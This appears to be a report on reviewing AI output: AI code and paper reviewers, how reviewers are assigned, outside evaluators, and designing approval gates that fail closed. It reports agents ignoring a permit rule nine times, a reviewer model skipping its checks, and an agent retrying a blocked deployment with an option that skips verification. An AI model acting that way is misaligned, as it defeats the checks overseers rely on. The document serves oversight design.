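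AI reviewers were better as an addition to a human panel than as a replacement for it. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as another human did (26%). About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct. But all three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human criticisms, partly because they repeated one another. Criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs, compared with about 3% for two humans.

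The scientists' comments explain some of the difference. Their most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that an AI reviewer didn't know what was normal in the field. One AI reviewer demanded that particle physicists publish details that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps internal. In another 37 comments, scientists said an AI reviewer had reported something as missing when it was in the paper. One complained that a study of air pollution had ignored a known bias in climate models, although the paper had an equation to correct for it.

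AI reviewers can overlook real omissions and also report false ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the false ones to agents that lose details when they summarise long files. Requiring the agent to search the whole document before it reports a gap should help prevent this. Real omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to know what should be there. A list of required statements might help it catch the predictable ones.

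The AI reviewers did best at laborious checks. In 28 comments, scientists praised them for reading the authors' code, which exposed programming errors and mismatches between the code and the paper. One scientist admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes too long.

### When an AI reviewer skips its checks

An AI reviewer can skip checks even though it doesn't get tired. In *Counting the Bandages*, Solomon Lijo tested how much Claude Sonnet 5.5 checks depending on what it is told about the producer's error rate. The model reviewed short briefs with nine financial figures each, and could look up the figures one at a time in companies' official filings, which were too recent to be in its training data. The prompt set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per error that reached the client. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5%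 of the briefs contained an error (27/600).

The reviewer checked either every figure or none in 96% of cases. When the stated error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5% it checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or higher it always did. It rarely checked only some of the figures, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors in a separate test.

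Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of the briefs contained an error when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 9 of the 40 briefs reached the client with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. An error rate of 30% implies 12 faulty briefs, so the catch rate fell from 100% to about 25%. Using the times set in the prompt, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the errors it missed added 135 minutes per brief.

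Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the producer's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. It could recognise errors, since it corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed. A team should therefore withhold the producer's track record from an AI reviewer, or make the lookups compulsory. Lijo cites a similar result from code review, where removing misleading information restored the reviewers' ability to find faults.

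This was a small test of one model with explicit costs in its prompt, and other AI reviewers may behave differently. But both here and in the experiment where Claude Code failed to download the cited papers, the reviewer had access to the evidence and often didn't look at it.

### OpenAI's reviewer gains the power to block

By December 2025, an AI reviewer read every pull request at OpenAI and left comments. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into its own research systems and another company's, *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (Help Net Security, 2026) described OpenAI's use of AI tools to validate code changes and find vulnerabilities. By September, an AI security review checked every engineer's pull request and could block the merge without human intervention, according to *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code*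 (Four Signals, 2026), which summarizes an article in The New Stack. OpenAI calls its review models "superhuman" on its own benchmarks for correctness and security.

The company's more detailed figures cover its advisory reviewer in 2025. According to Trębacz and colleagues, it commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. These rates don't measure how often authors disagreed with the reviewer, because an author might agree with a comment but postpone the fix, or make a needless change to satisfy the reviewer.

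OpenAI also tested the reviewer on bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer caught a smaller share of these bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code. The reviewer and the coding agent use the same model, so the weakness of self-review could again explain the difference, but Codex's bugs may also be harder to find. The test can't measure how many bugs go unnoticed by all reviewers, because it includes only those that an AI had already found.

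Two of OpenAI's customers have also reported results. The software company Intuit found that 87% of its AI security reviewer's findings were real vulnerabilities, which it fixed, according to OpenAI. That precision is good, but it doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the reviewer missed. The monitoring company Datadog tried Codex on past changes that had caused incidents, and its engineers judged that the AI's feedback would have made a difference in about 22% of cases, according to 3L3C's *AI Code Review at Scale*. Human reviewers had presumably approved these changes, so 22% is a rough estimate of the share of their serious misses that an AI reviewer would catch. However, the engineers were judging with hindsight, and the AI would still have missed most of the incidents.

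### Claude Ship gains the power to approve

Anthropic's AI reviewer, Code Review, also had only an advisory role when it launched in March 2026. A Reddit post by ClaudeOfficial said the tool would not approve anything: "That's still a human call." Several agents inspect a pull request, verify what they find and rank the problems by severity. Code output per engineer at Anthropic had grown by 200% in a year, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), and customers complained that people were skimming many pull requests.

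In November, Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which can approve code changes. It combines Code Review with two new agents, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). PR Steward repairs failed tests and responds to reviewers' comments, but can't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals checks the change against a policy the team wrote, then either approves it or asks for a human reviewer. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that if the team has also turned on automatic merging, a change can enter the product without a person approving or merging it.

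The policy determines how much human review remains. Spargo (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that, at Anthropic, updates to written instructions may need no human reviewer, ordinary product changes may need one, and the riskiest changes may need two. Anthropic advises most customers to start in a mode where Claude Approvals only reports what it would have decided. A team could use that period to test the tool with planted errors, because agreement with human approvers doesn't show that either is right.

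Anthropic's own figures are favourable but incomplete. After it adopted Code Review, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to InfoQ (2026). According to the Reddit post, engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. But that figure excludes wrong findings that engineers ignored without marking, and Trębacz noted in her talk that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge whether a review comment is correct.

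Between June and September, the team that develops Claude Code more than doubled its merged pull requests, and the proportion it later reverted fell by over 40%, according to company figures in The Tech Portal. If merged pull requests had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would have risen by 20%. Claude's review was only one layer of the team's process, so it may not have caused the improvement. Anthropic warns that the service "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. The company's figures don't measure how many faulty changes the AI approved or how often people overruled it.

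Claude also writes most of that team's code, so the same family of models can write, review, repair and approve a change. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own faulty programs. Claude Ship may do much better, since it uses several agents that can search the whole code base, but its errors are still likely to correlate with those of the model that wrote the code. A team that uses Claude Ship should not count its agents as independent reviewers of Claude's code.

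### Whether to keep a human reviewer

AI review is most valuable when nobody else would review the work. By April 2026, about a third of pull requests at He's company no longer had any human review, and an AI that catches even half of their errors is a clear improvement.

AI review is usually cheap. GPT-5.5 reviewed a psychology paper for 30 cents, but Anthropic's Code Review generally costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes. The same money would buy 9 to 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Review can also be a waste when the output is already good. In another of Lijo's tests, an AI reviewer checked every figure in 20 briefs written by a cheaper model and found nothing to correct. Writing and reviewing the briefs this way cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write them alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

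AI reviewers also skip checks, which weakens the case for using them because they are patient. Skipping checks is easier to fix in software than in people, because a program can require every lookup and record whether it happened, but it can't make a tired human reviewer think about what they are reading.

Human reviewers are worth keeping mainly for what they know about the work. The scientists in Kim's study knew what was normal in their fields, and a developer may know that a customer depends on a feature missing from the specification. Such knowledge also helps reviewers notice omissions. But people overlook omissions too, so human approval adds little if the reviewer doesn't know the subject or has no time to read the work.

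An AI reviewer also can't be held accountable by a court or a customer for what it approved. When software approves changes automatically, the person who wrote the approval policy has in effect decided which changes nobody will read, and should be accountable for that decision.

An AI reviewer's wrong approvals are riskier than its wrong blocks, because a developer will notice a blocked change and can complain, while nobody may notice a bad approval until the fault does damage. Teams therefore have good reason to let an AI reviewer block work first, and to let it approve only the kinds of work where they have measured what share of faults it catches.

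## How reviewers are assigned

A team that lets software approve some work must still decide which outputs go to a person, and to which person. If the producer makes that choice, it can pick whoever asks the fewest questions. An assignment procedure takes the choice away from the producer, in six steps:

1. Grade the output by how much harm an error could do and how easily someone could undo it.
2. Decide from the grade whether the output needs a human reviewer, and whether it needs two.
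3. Exclude the producer, the person who commissioned the work, and anyone who reports to either of them.
4. Keep only the remaining people who know enough to recognise the likely errors.
5. Choose among them by rotation or at random, passing over anyone who has reached a daily limit.
6. Name a substitute who meets the same conditions.

Suppose a developer on a seven-person payroll team asks an AI agent to change the company's overtime calculation. A mistake could underpay hundreds of people. The company could repay them later, but some would miss their rent first, so the change needs two reviewers. Neither the developer nor the trainee who reports to her can review it. Of the other five people, three understand the overtime rules. The review software picks two of them at random and names the third as the substitute. If two of the three are ill, the change has to wait or the team has to borrow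 a reviewer from elsewhere.

### Grading the work

Harm and reversibility are separate questions. A wrong price on a website can cost a lot of money, but a shop can correct it within minutes. A court filing or a letter to a patient is much harder to take back. A simple grid is enough for most teams:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Exact checks, and a person reviews a sample later | One human reviewer |
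| Serious harm | One human reviewer | Two human reviewers who work separately |

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two questions into one scale. It specifies how to give AI agents controlled access to an application's data and functions. Low-risk functions typically only read data or do something trivial to reverse. Medium-risk functions make changes to data that are probably reversible or have limited effects. High-risk functions include permanent deletion and bulk exports. One scale is easier to apply, but it can understate the risk of reading data. For example, if an agent reads an employee's medical file, nobody can undo the disclosure, even though the database hasn't changed.

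The producer shouldn't set the grade, or it could avoid review by calling its work harmless. In OpenPort the grade belongs to the function, so an agent can't choose it. But a £5 refund then gets the same grade as a £50,000 one, unless the team defines separate functions or adds a rule about amounts.

### Deny, allow or ask

People can't review every action an agent takes. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common way to choose which ones need human review. Software first blocks any action that matches a list of forbidden actions, then approves any that matches a list of low-risk ones. Everything else goes to a person.

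The order in which the software applies the rules matters. Suppose one rule allows an agent to edit any file in a project, and another forbids it to edit the password file. If the software applied the "allow" rule first, the agent could change the passwords. It also matters that actions not covered by any rule go to a person, because nobody can foresee everything an agent might do.

The pattern is meant to reduce the number of prompts people approve by reflex, but this depends on how well the lists fit the work. If the categories are too coarse, the software blocks safe actions. Huang and Zhou warn that very fine categories become a burden to maintain. An "allow" rule also permits every action it matches, including the least safe one.

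Teams can put too many decisions in the "ask" category, as Yan's participants did. If a team knows that an agent should never do something, it should put that action on the forbidden list instead of trusting a busy person to refuse it later.

OpenPort is stricter about actions that change data. By default, each request becomes a draft that waits for approval. An administrator can let some requests run automatically, but only for a limited period. The agent must also supply a written justification for high-risk requests to run this way. The formal condition requires only that the justification is not empty, so an auditor can read it later, but a bad reason doesn't block the request.

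### Enforcing the exclusions

Software can block self-approval, so the rule doesn't depend on everyone remembering it. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls which company documents AI agents may rely on. In its governed mode, every new document starts as a draft, and agents can use only published versions. Authors may not publish their own versions, even if they have the authority to approve other people's documents.

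ContextNest makes this check in the API, the interface every program must use to change a document's status, so an author's approval request is rejected however it is sent. If the system only hid the "approve" button from authors, an author could still send the same request with a short script.

However, the rule is off by default, and documents in a new collection are approved as soon as they are created. That suits a person working alone, but a team that forgets to change the setting has no gate. The rule compares identities, so an author with two accounts could pass it. An agent could also pass it by using a colleague's account, a problem that Sulpovar and colleagues leave to other security measures.

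Separate credentials make such impersonation harder. An OpenPort agent has a key that lets it request a change and see whether anyone has approved it. Administrators approve changes through a separate interface, which the agent's key can't open. This protection fails if anyone gives the agent an administrator's credentials. OpenPort also leaves it to each organisation to stop administrators from approving requests made by their own agents.

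### The person who asked for the change

A rule against authors approving their own work depends on identifying the author, who is less obvious when an agent does the writing. GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, runs many of its agents through service accounts, which are accounts for software. If GitLab named the service account as the author, the person who instructed the agent could approve its work, and the log would show different names for the author and the approver.

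GitLab attributes the merge request (its term for a pull request) to the person who started the agent. GitLab's *Composite identity* explains that several security and accounting frameworks typically forbid the same person from writing a change and approving it for release. GitLab treats prompting an AI to write code as equivalent to writing it. The agent gets only the access that both the person and the service account have, so nobody can use it to gain extra access.

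GitHub also doesn't count the requester's approval. It lists Copilot as the author of the agent's commits (saved changes to the code) and the requester as co-author. When an agent runs on a schedule or in response to an event, GitHub attributes its work to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve it either. The agent itself can't approve or merge a pull request.

Since August 2026, Copilot's separate code reviewer has given full reviews to pull requests that the Copilot agent opens, according to GitHub (2026), and administrators can now let its approval count toward the required number. GitHub did not specify in its September announcement whether that approval counts when Copilot also wrote the change. If it does, the person who requested the change might be able to merge it without a second person reviewing it. A team that turns on Copilot's approvals should test this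 with a harmless change first, or stop Copilot from approving changes to the most important files.

A reviewer who repairs two lines of an agent's change also becomes one of its producers, and will tend to see those lines as correct. GitLab's *Merge request approvals* describes settings that prevent the creator of a merge request, and anyone who has added commits to it, from approving it. An administrator can enforce these settings across a whole installation, so individual projects can't switch them off.

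### When the exclusions leave nobody

Strict exclusions can leave a change with no eligible approver. The GitLab feature request *Set "Prevent approvals by commit author" option per branch* describes a long-lived branch to which every eligible approver has added commits. One workaround it lists is to change the rule so that the merge request needs no approval. This lets the merge proceed, but it removes the gate from a large change that the whole team has worked on.

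Naming a substitute in advance is better. Miami University's *Best Practice* requires an approver who is neither the author nor a committer. If nobody on the team qualifies, staff are expected to find a suitable person on another development or operations team. The substitute will usually know the program less well than the people who have worked on it. For a risky change, the team can ask one of the excluded people to explain the program to the substitute after the substitute has read the change.

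Exceptions for software need as much attention as exceptions for people. Since version 18.2, GitLab has let administrators exempt chosen service accounts and access tokens from approval policies, according to GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies*. This helps with routine jobs such as automatic version updates. But an agent that can use an exempt token needs no reviewer for its changes, so a team should keep a list of exempt tokens and check which agents can use them.

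These settings compare accounts and ignore positions in the company, so the software accepts a trainee's approval of a manager's change even if the trainee would be afraid to refuse. A team that wants reviewers with the authority to say no has to add reporting lines to the list of exclusions itself.

### Matching reviewers to the work

After applying the exclusions, the team needs a reviewer who can recognise the likely errors. Seniority is a poor substitute for this knowledge, as teaching experience was when Dong's experts judged the biology video. A payroll change, for example, needs a reviewer who knows the overtime rules, and that may be a junior accountant.

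ContextNest finds the person responsible for a document by looking first for someone assigned to the document itself, then to its folder, then to one of its tags, and finally to the whole collection. Every document therefore has someone responsible for it. But the search stops at the first match, even if that person wrote the document or is on holiday, so each area needs at least two reviewers.

When several people qualify, the team can rotate among them or choose one at random. Rotation spreads the work evenly, but it is predictable, and an author could hold back a weak change until a lenient reviewer's turn. Random choice prevents this and also varies the pairs, so two colleagues are less likely to get used to approving each other's work.

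When work needs two reviewers, each should record a verdict before hearing the other's. GitLab's *UX Proposal* suggests a group approval step for decisions that need more than one person's confirmation. Several people see an agent's plan, debate it, edit it and formally approve it. Debate can bring out knowledge that one person lacks, but can also spread one person's mistake to the group. Anyone who edits the plan also becomes one of its producers. The group could avoid both problems by collecting separate verdicts first and leaving the editing to the agent or its operator.

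### Trials of naming one reviewer

Software companies often assign a change to a whole team, and each member can then assume that someone else will read it. Psychologists call this the bystander effect. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of a remedy at Meta, with about 12,500 code authors. Changes that would have gone only to a team also went to a recommended individual, and the time it took to get a review fell substantially.

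Spreading the work more evenly was harder. In another trial, with about 28,000 authors, Rigby and colleagues changed the recommendations to take work away from the busiest reviewers, with mixed results. Those reviewers may be busy because they know the most, in which case balancing the work means recommending people who know less.

A recommendation also changes little if the author already knows whom to ask. *Does Reviewer Recommendation Help Developers?* (Kovalenko et al., 2018) studied more than 21,000 code reviews at a company that used a reviewer recommendation system and found no evidence that it influenced whom developers chose. Developers considered the suggestions relevant but said these rarely added anything, and a larger study at a second company confirmed this.

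GitLab now offers a similar tool. According to GitLab, it recommends one reviewer based on workload, time zone, availability and expertise, explains the choice, and lets the author assign that person with one click. This should help authors who don't know whom to ask. But the author makes the final choice and can still pick a lenient friend.

None of this work shows that a particular way of assigning reviewers helps them catch more errors. People who know they are the only reviewer of a change might read it more carefully, or they might just get to it sooner. A team could test this by planting the same errors in changes that it assigns in different ways.

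### How much time each change gets

A load limit has to be based on the time reviewers actually have. Suppose six reviewers each have two hours a day, and 60 changes arrive daily. That gives them 720 minutes in total, or 12 minutes per change. If the volume doubles to 120 changes and the reviewers have no more time, they get 6 minutes per change. Reviewers at He's company faced a similar doubling.

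Halving the review time can make some checks impossible, though it does not necessarily halve the catch rate. If a reviewer needs eight minutes to find the customer's contract and compare it with the change, they can do so in a 12-minute review but not in a 6-minute one. In the shorter review, even a careful reviewer will miss every error that can be found only by checking the contract.

Twelve minutes per review is also optimistic. If a fifth of the 60 changes need another review after repairs, the team has 72 reviews to do and 10 minutes for each. If instead half of the 60 changes need two reviewers, it has 90 reviews to do and 8 minutes for each.

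If 60 changes a day are assigned purely at random among six reviewers, each gets 10 on average. But on more than a third of days, at least one reviewer gets 15 or more, which leaves that person at most 8 minutes per change. Limiting each reviewer to 12 changes a day leaves at least 10 minutes for each one. When all six reach the limit, the remaining changes should wait until the next day, because assigning them anyway would shorten the reviews again.

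If the volume stays at 120, the team could double the number of reviewers or the hours they spend on review. It could also assign reviewers by grade. Suppose 72 of the 120 changes are low-risk enough for exact checks alone, 36 need one reviewer and 12 need two. That makes 60 human reviews, so each one gets 12 minutes again. The reviewers would need a little extra time to sample the other 72 changes and check whether the team had graded them correctly.

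### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the press reported that Amazon had adopted a rule for assigning reviewers specifically to AI-assisted work. Its shopping site had suffered several outages, including one in which customers couldn't check out or see prices. Amazon said at the time that a software deployment had caused that outage, according to Fortune (2026).

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises a Financial Times report on an internal email and briefing. The briefing linked a trend of incidents to AI-assisted changes, among other causes. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from a document before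 the meeting about the outages.

Amazon disputed the reported cause of the incidents and the reported approval rule in a statement that Quinn (2026) dates to 11 March in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread too far, and said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools were false.

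Amazon does seem to have tightened its approvals in another way. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes internal documents about a 90-day programme for roughly 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers who changed these systems would need additional approvals and fuller documentation. A spokesperson told the magazine it was inaccurate to say that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior sign-off for every AI-assisted change. Amazon could still have required stricter approvals for critical systems, whether or not AI wrote the change. The public evidence doesn't settle whether managers planned the broader rule and dropped it, or whether the first reports misdescribed the programme.

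The programme for critical systems is the better design because it grades work by the harm an error could do and doesn't rely on engineers to declare that they used AI. By Amazon's account, a rule for AI-written code would not have covered the one incident that involved AI, because a person acted on the AI's advice. The reported rule would also leave reviews to a small group. If only two of the six reviewers in the earlier example were senior and they had to sign off all 60 changes, they would have 4 minutes for each change.

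### Legal models for choosing reviewers

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two reviewers in one narrow case, remote biometric identification, such as a camera network that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. An organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and these areas are some of the most likely uses.

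The clause is a useful model because it requires two people to verify the match separately, not just sign off on it. But its exclusions are weak, because the Act's preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two. Someone who started the search and hopes for a match can therefore help confirm it.

The Act originally scheduled this requirement for August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Under that proposal, they would apply to systems of this kind by December 2027 at the latest. Anyone relying on the clause will need to check which date now applies.

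US bank supervisors have described the qualities a reviewer needs instead of setting a number of reviewers. In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. The models were quantitative methods such as credit-scoring formulas, and the reviewers examined the method, not every decision it produced.

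According to the 2011 guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and when their pay rewards good criticism. They need technical knowledge to find faults, and enough standing in the bank to make someone fix them. An organisation can check its reviewers against these three criteria for any kind of AI output. The 2011 text was guidance, not a regulation, and agencies can replace guidance without a new law, so a bank should check what its supervisor currently applies.

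### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Bank supervision has also influenced how AI companies admit outside reviewers. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees, and compared the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with four organisations that study or test AI models. The terms of these arrangements are described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

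| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Evaluators publish independently |
| Company's control over the text | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

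METR's broader access at Anthropic gives it more independence of information, since an evaluator who can look around may find a problem that nobody thought to include in an agreed scope. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, which may notice different problems. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, so the terms in the table don't apply to all of its outside reviews.

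Both arrangements go further than some earlier outside testing. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and lets outside teams use their own methods to assess particular capabilities. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning.

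Redactions can weaken a report even when the company has no veto, because readers can't evaluate the missing information. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR partly addressed this problem by stating that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR about this, but not the company that made the redactions.

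The companies still decided which evaluators to admit, and OpenAI also had a say in what each would examine. A producer that chooses its own reviewer can favour a lenient one, and an evaluator that wants continued access has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove that incentive by assigning evaluators from an approved list. Until then, the evaluators' right to publish is an important protection, although a critical report doesn't by itself stop a release.

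## How a failed gate stops the work

A refusal stops the work only if the next step can't run without an approval. To check this, a team can list the states an output passes through and who can move it from one to another.

| From | To | Who makes the move |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Under review | The gate's software, which records the exact version |
| Under review | Approved | The approver |
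| Under review | Refused | The reviewer, or an exact check |
| Refused | Submitted | The producer, with a changed version |
| Under review or refused | Overridden | Someone with the authority to override, who gives a reason |
| Approved or overridden | Released | The release software, if the approval or override is still valid |
| Approved or overridden | Submitted | The gate's software, if the output changes or the approval expires |

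The producer can only submit or withdraw work. Work can't go directly from "submitted" or "under review" to "released", so it stays where it is until someone finishes reviewing it. The producer must also be unable to edit the states, because otherwise it could mark its own work "approved". Jarmak therefore assigns proposing a change, checking it and releasing it to three separate parts of the system.

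### Why an instruction to wait is not enough

Many teams tell an agent in writing to wait for approval. The model usually interprets the instruction correctly, but nothing stops the work if the agent continues without approval.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes a gate that required every pull request to include a permit, a file that stated the scope and risk of the change and pointed to evidence that it worked. The project's instructions told agents in bold type not to treat the permit as optional. Agents skipped the permit, broke it or went around it nine times, and all nine changes reached the main code. One agent had read and acknowledged the rule before ignoring it. Meiklejohn then wrote a script to block changes without a permit, but it worked only in copies of the project where someone had installed it. Meiklejohn compares the result to a height-limit sign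 at a car park, which a driver can ignore, unlike a steel bar.

This is one developer's account, with no information on how often agents complied. But even rare lapses are a problem if each one releases unreviewed work. The release software should check for a valid approval itself immediately before each release, and the agent should have no way to turn off the check or release anything by another route. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried it with an option that skips verification.

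### Fail-closed and fail-open gates

The release software also needs a rule for when the reviewer doesn't answer. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, can send each requested change to a separate reviewer service before accepting it. By default it waits 10 seconds for a reply. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, if no reply arrives, the default setting, "Fail", rejects the request, which makes the gate fail-closed. The "Ignore" setting lets the request continue, which makes the gate fail-open.

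Fail-open and fail-closed gates give the same results while the review service is running, so a team may not notice which one it has. Suppose the service receives 1,000 requests a day, 50 of them wrong, and catches 60% of the wrong ones. If it is down for a tenth of the day, a fail-open gate passes about 100 requests without review. Five of these are wrong, and the service would have caught three. A fail-closed gate stops all five but also delays 95 correct requests. Fail-open may be the better choice for a spelling check, but not for payments. It is also risky when a flood of work could overload the reviewer, because the gate would then pass work without review when volume is highest.

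The log should distinguish a reviewer being unavailable from a reviewer rejecting the work, as Kubernetes does in its counts of rejected requests. Jarmak likewise recommends that a check that couldn't start block the work without counting against it. Otherwise the producer might try to repair an output that has nothing wrong with it.

A gate can also let work through because the reviewer never receives it. In an example from Kubernetes, a rule sends changes for review only if they arrive through an old version of the Kubernetes interface. After Kubernetes removed that version, changes arrived through the new one and the rule no longer applied to them. The "Fail" setting doesn't help because the review service hasn't failed.

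#### Jarmak's audit of her own queue

A gate can fail open by accident, as Jarmak's approval queue did when a component was missing and some scripts bypassed it. Her audit also found that commands could run without the validation the gate was meant to provide, so the command that ran might not have matched the proposal the person saw.

Another of her systems had a similar fault. It was designed to block any code change until someone had reproduced the bug, but it allowed changes when a program it relied on was missing. Jarmak recorded this as a known weakness instead of counting the gate as protection just because it was installed.

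A gate can fail for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's judgement. In both cases, a missing file made the gate useless, and a team that read only the written policy would have thought it was working. Both cases come from one engineer's systems, so they don't establish how common such faults are.

### What an approval covers

Suppose a lawyer checks every citation in a brief and approves it at 4 p.m. At 5 p.m. a colleague asks the model to cut two pages, and while cutting them the model replaces a real case with an invented one. At 6 p.m. the filing software looks up the brief by name, finds the 4 p.m. approval and sends the brief to the court, although nobody has checked the new citation.

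The approval should have applied only to the text the lawyer read. Software can enforce this by storing a fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if anyone alters a single character. At 6 p.m. the fingerprints would differ, and the brief would go back to "submitted".

An approval for an action needs limits. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a gate where each approval covers one exact action, works once and soon expires. Just before releasing a request, the gate rebuilds it, compares it with the approved one and marks the approval as used. An approval to refund 40 units of currency doesn't cover a refund of 30, even though the smaller refund seems safer. If two copies of an agent present the same approval, only one can use it. This protection depends on a single shared record, because two separate databases could each accept the same approval.

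Such strict matching doesn't have to slow down the last step. Wang tested the gate with 4,800 writes to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. When the system got approval in advance, 95% of the final checks took less than about 11 milliseconds. But getting approvals early made the whole process longer, so it helps only if the work would have had to wait anyway.

The single-use rule prevents an old approval from covering a new action. Anthropic's auto mode uses an AI classifier instead of the user to approve or block its coding agent's actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier.

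An approval can also go stale when the output stays the same but the facts around it change. A higher court might overrule a case cited in the brief the day after the lawyer checked it. A matching fingerprint can't reveal this, so approvals need an expiry date. Some of these changes are easier to detect in code. If a project cancels outdated approvals, GitHub also cancels them when the version of the code that a change is based on has moved, according to its *security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023).

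Cancelling approvals too readily wastes reviewers' time. Atlassian found that a rule on its code-hosting service could reset approvals even when the proposed change was identical, for example after someone reworded its description. In *We are introducing a new premium merge condition in the repository settings*, Atlassian announced an option to keep the approval in such cases. Without it, reviewers would have to approve the same code repeatedly and might stop checking it.

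### Checkpoints and tests of the gate

A person may take hours to decide, so the agent needs a way to stop and continue later. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) treats human approval as a checkpoint, where the system halts the agent, saves the state of the run, and resumes it after the decision. The saved state should include the exact output under review. If the system reran the agent after the approval, the model might write something different, and the approval wouldn't apply to it.

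Song recommends two automatic tests of each checkpoint. One confirms that the system halts before the agent changes anything outside the run, such as by sending an email, and that it saves a usable checkpoint. The other resumes the run with a simulated approval and then a simulated refusal, and confirms that the agent follows the rules in both cases. A team that approves nearly everything can easily neglect to test refusals, because it sees only approvals work every day.

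Jarmak would also disable each component the gate relies on, one at a time, and try every other route to the same action. Together with the limits on approvals, this gives a short set of tests:

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Approve the output and leave it unchanged | The system releases it once |
| Refuse the output | The system doesn't release it by any route |
| Approve the output, then change one character | The approval lapses |
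| Use the same approval twice | The second attempt fails |
| Wait until the approval has expired | The system doesn't release the output |
| Switch off the reviewer or a component it needs | The system releases nothing and records an error |

A team should run these tests on an isolated copy of the system. If the gate doesn't work, the test will carry out the action the gate should have stopped.

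How often a long run should stop for a check depends on how much effort the check takes and how much work a failure would destroy. Suppose each step of a task has a 1% chance of going wrong, a check takes as much effort as two steps, and a failed check sends the agent back to its last checkpoint. If the checks catch every error, checking after every step takes about 3.0 steps of effort for each step completed. Checking only once, after 100 steps, takes about 2.8, because the agent often has to start again. The most efficient interval is about 13 steps, which takes 1.3. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the best interval, and in tests with GPT-6 Astra its predictions matched the most efficient interval at every level of checking effort tried. This calculation applies to work that an agent can redo. An action that nobody can undo needs a gate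 before it, whatever the interval.

### What happens after a refusal

After a refusal, the producer most often gets the reason, fixes the output and submits it as a new version. Jarmak would allow another attempt only if something outside the model has supplied new evidence, such as a failed test. Without it, the model is probably guessing again. The producer also shouldn't look for another way to do what the reviewer refused. Song's rules forbid an agent from getting around a refusal by using a different tool or passing the job to another agent.

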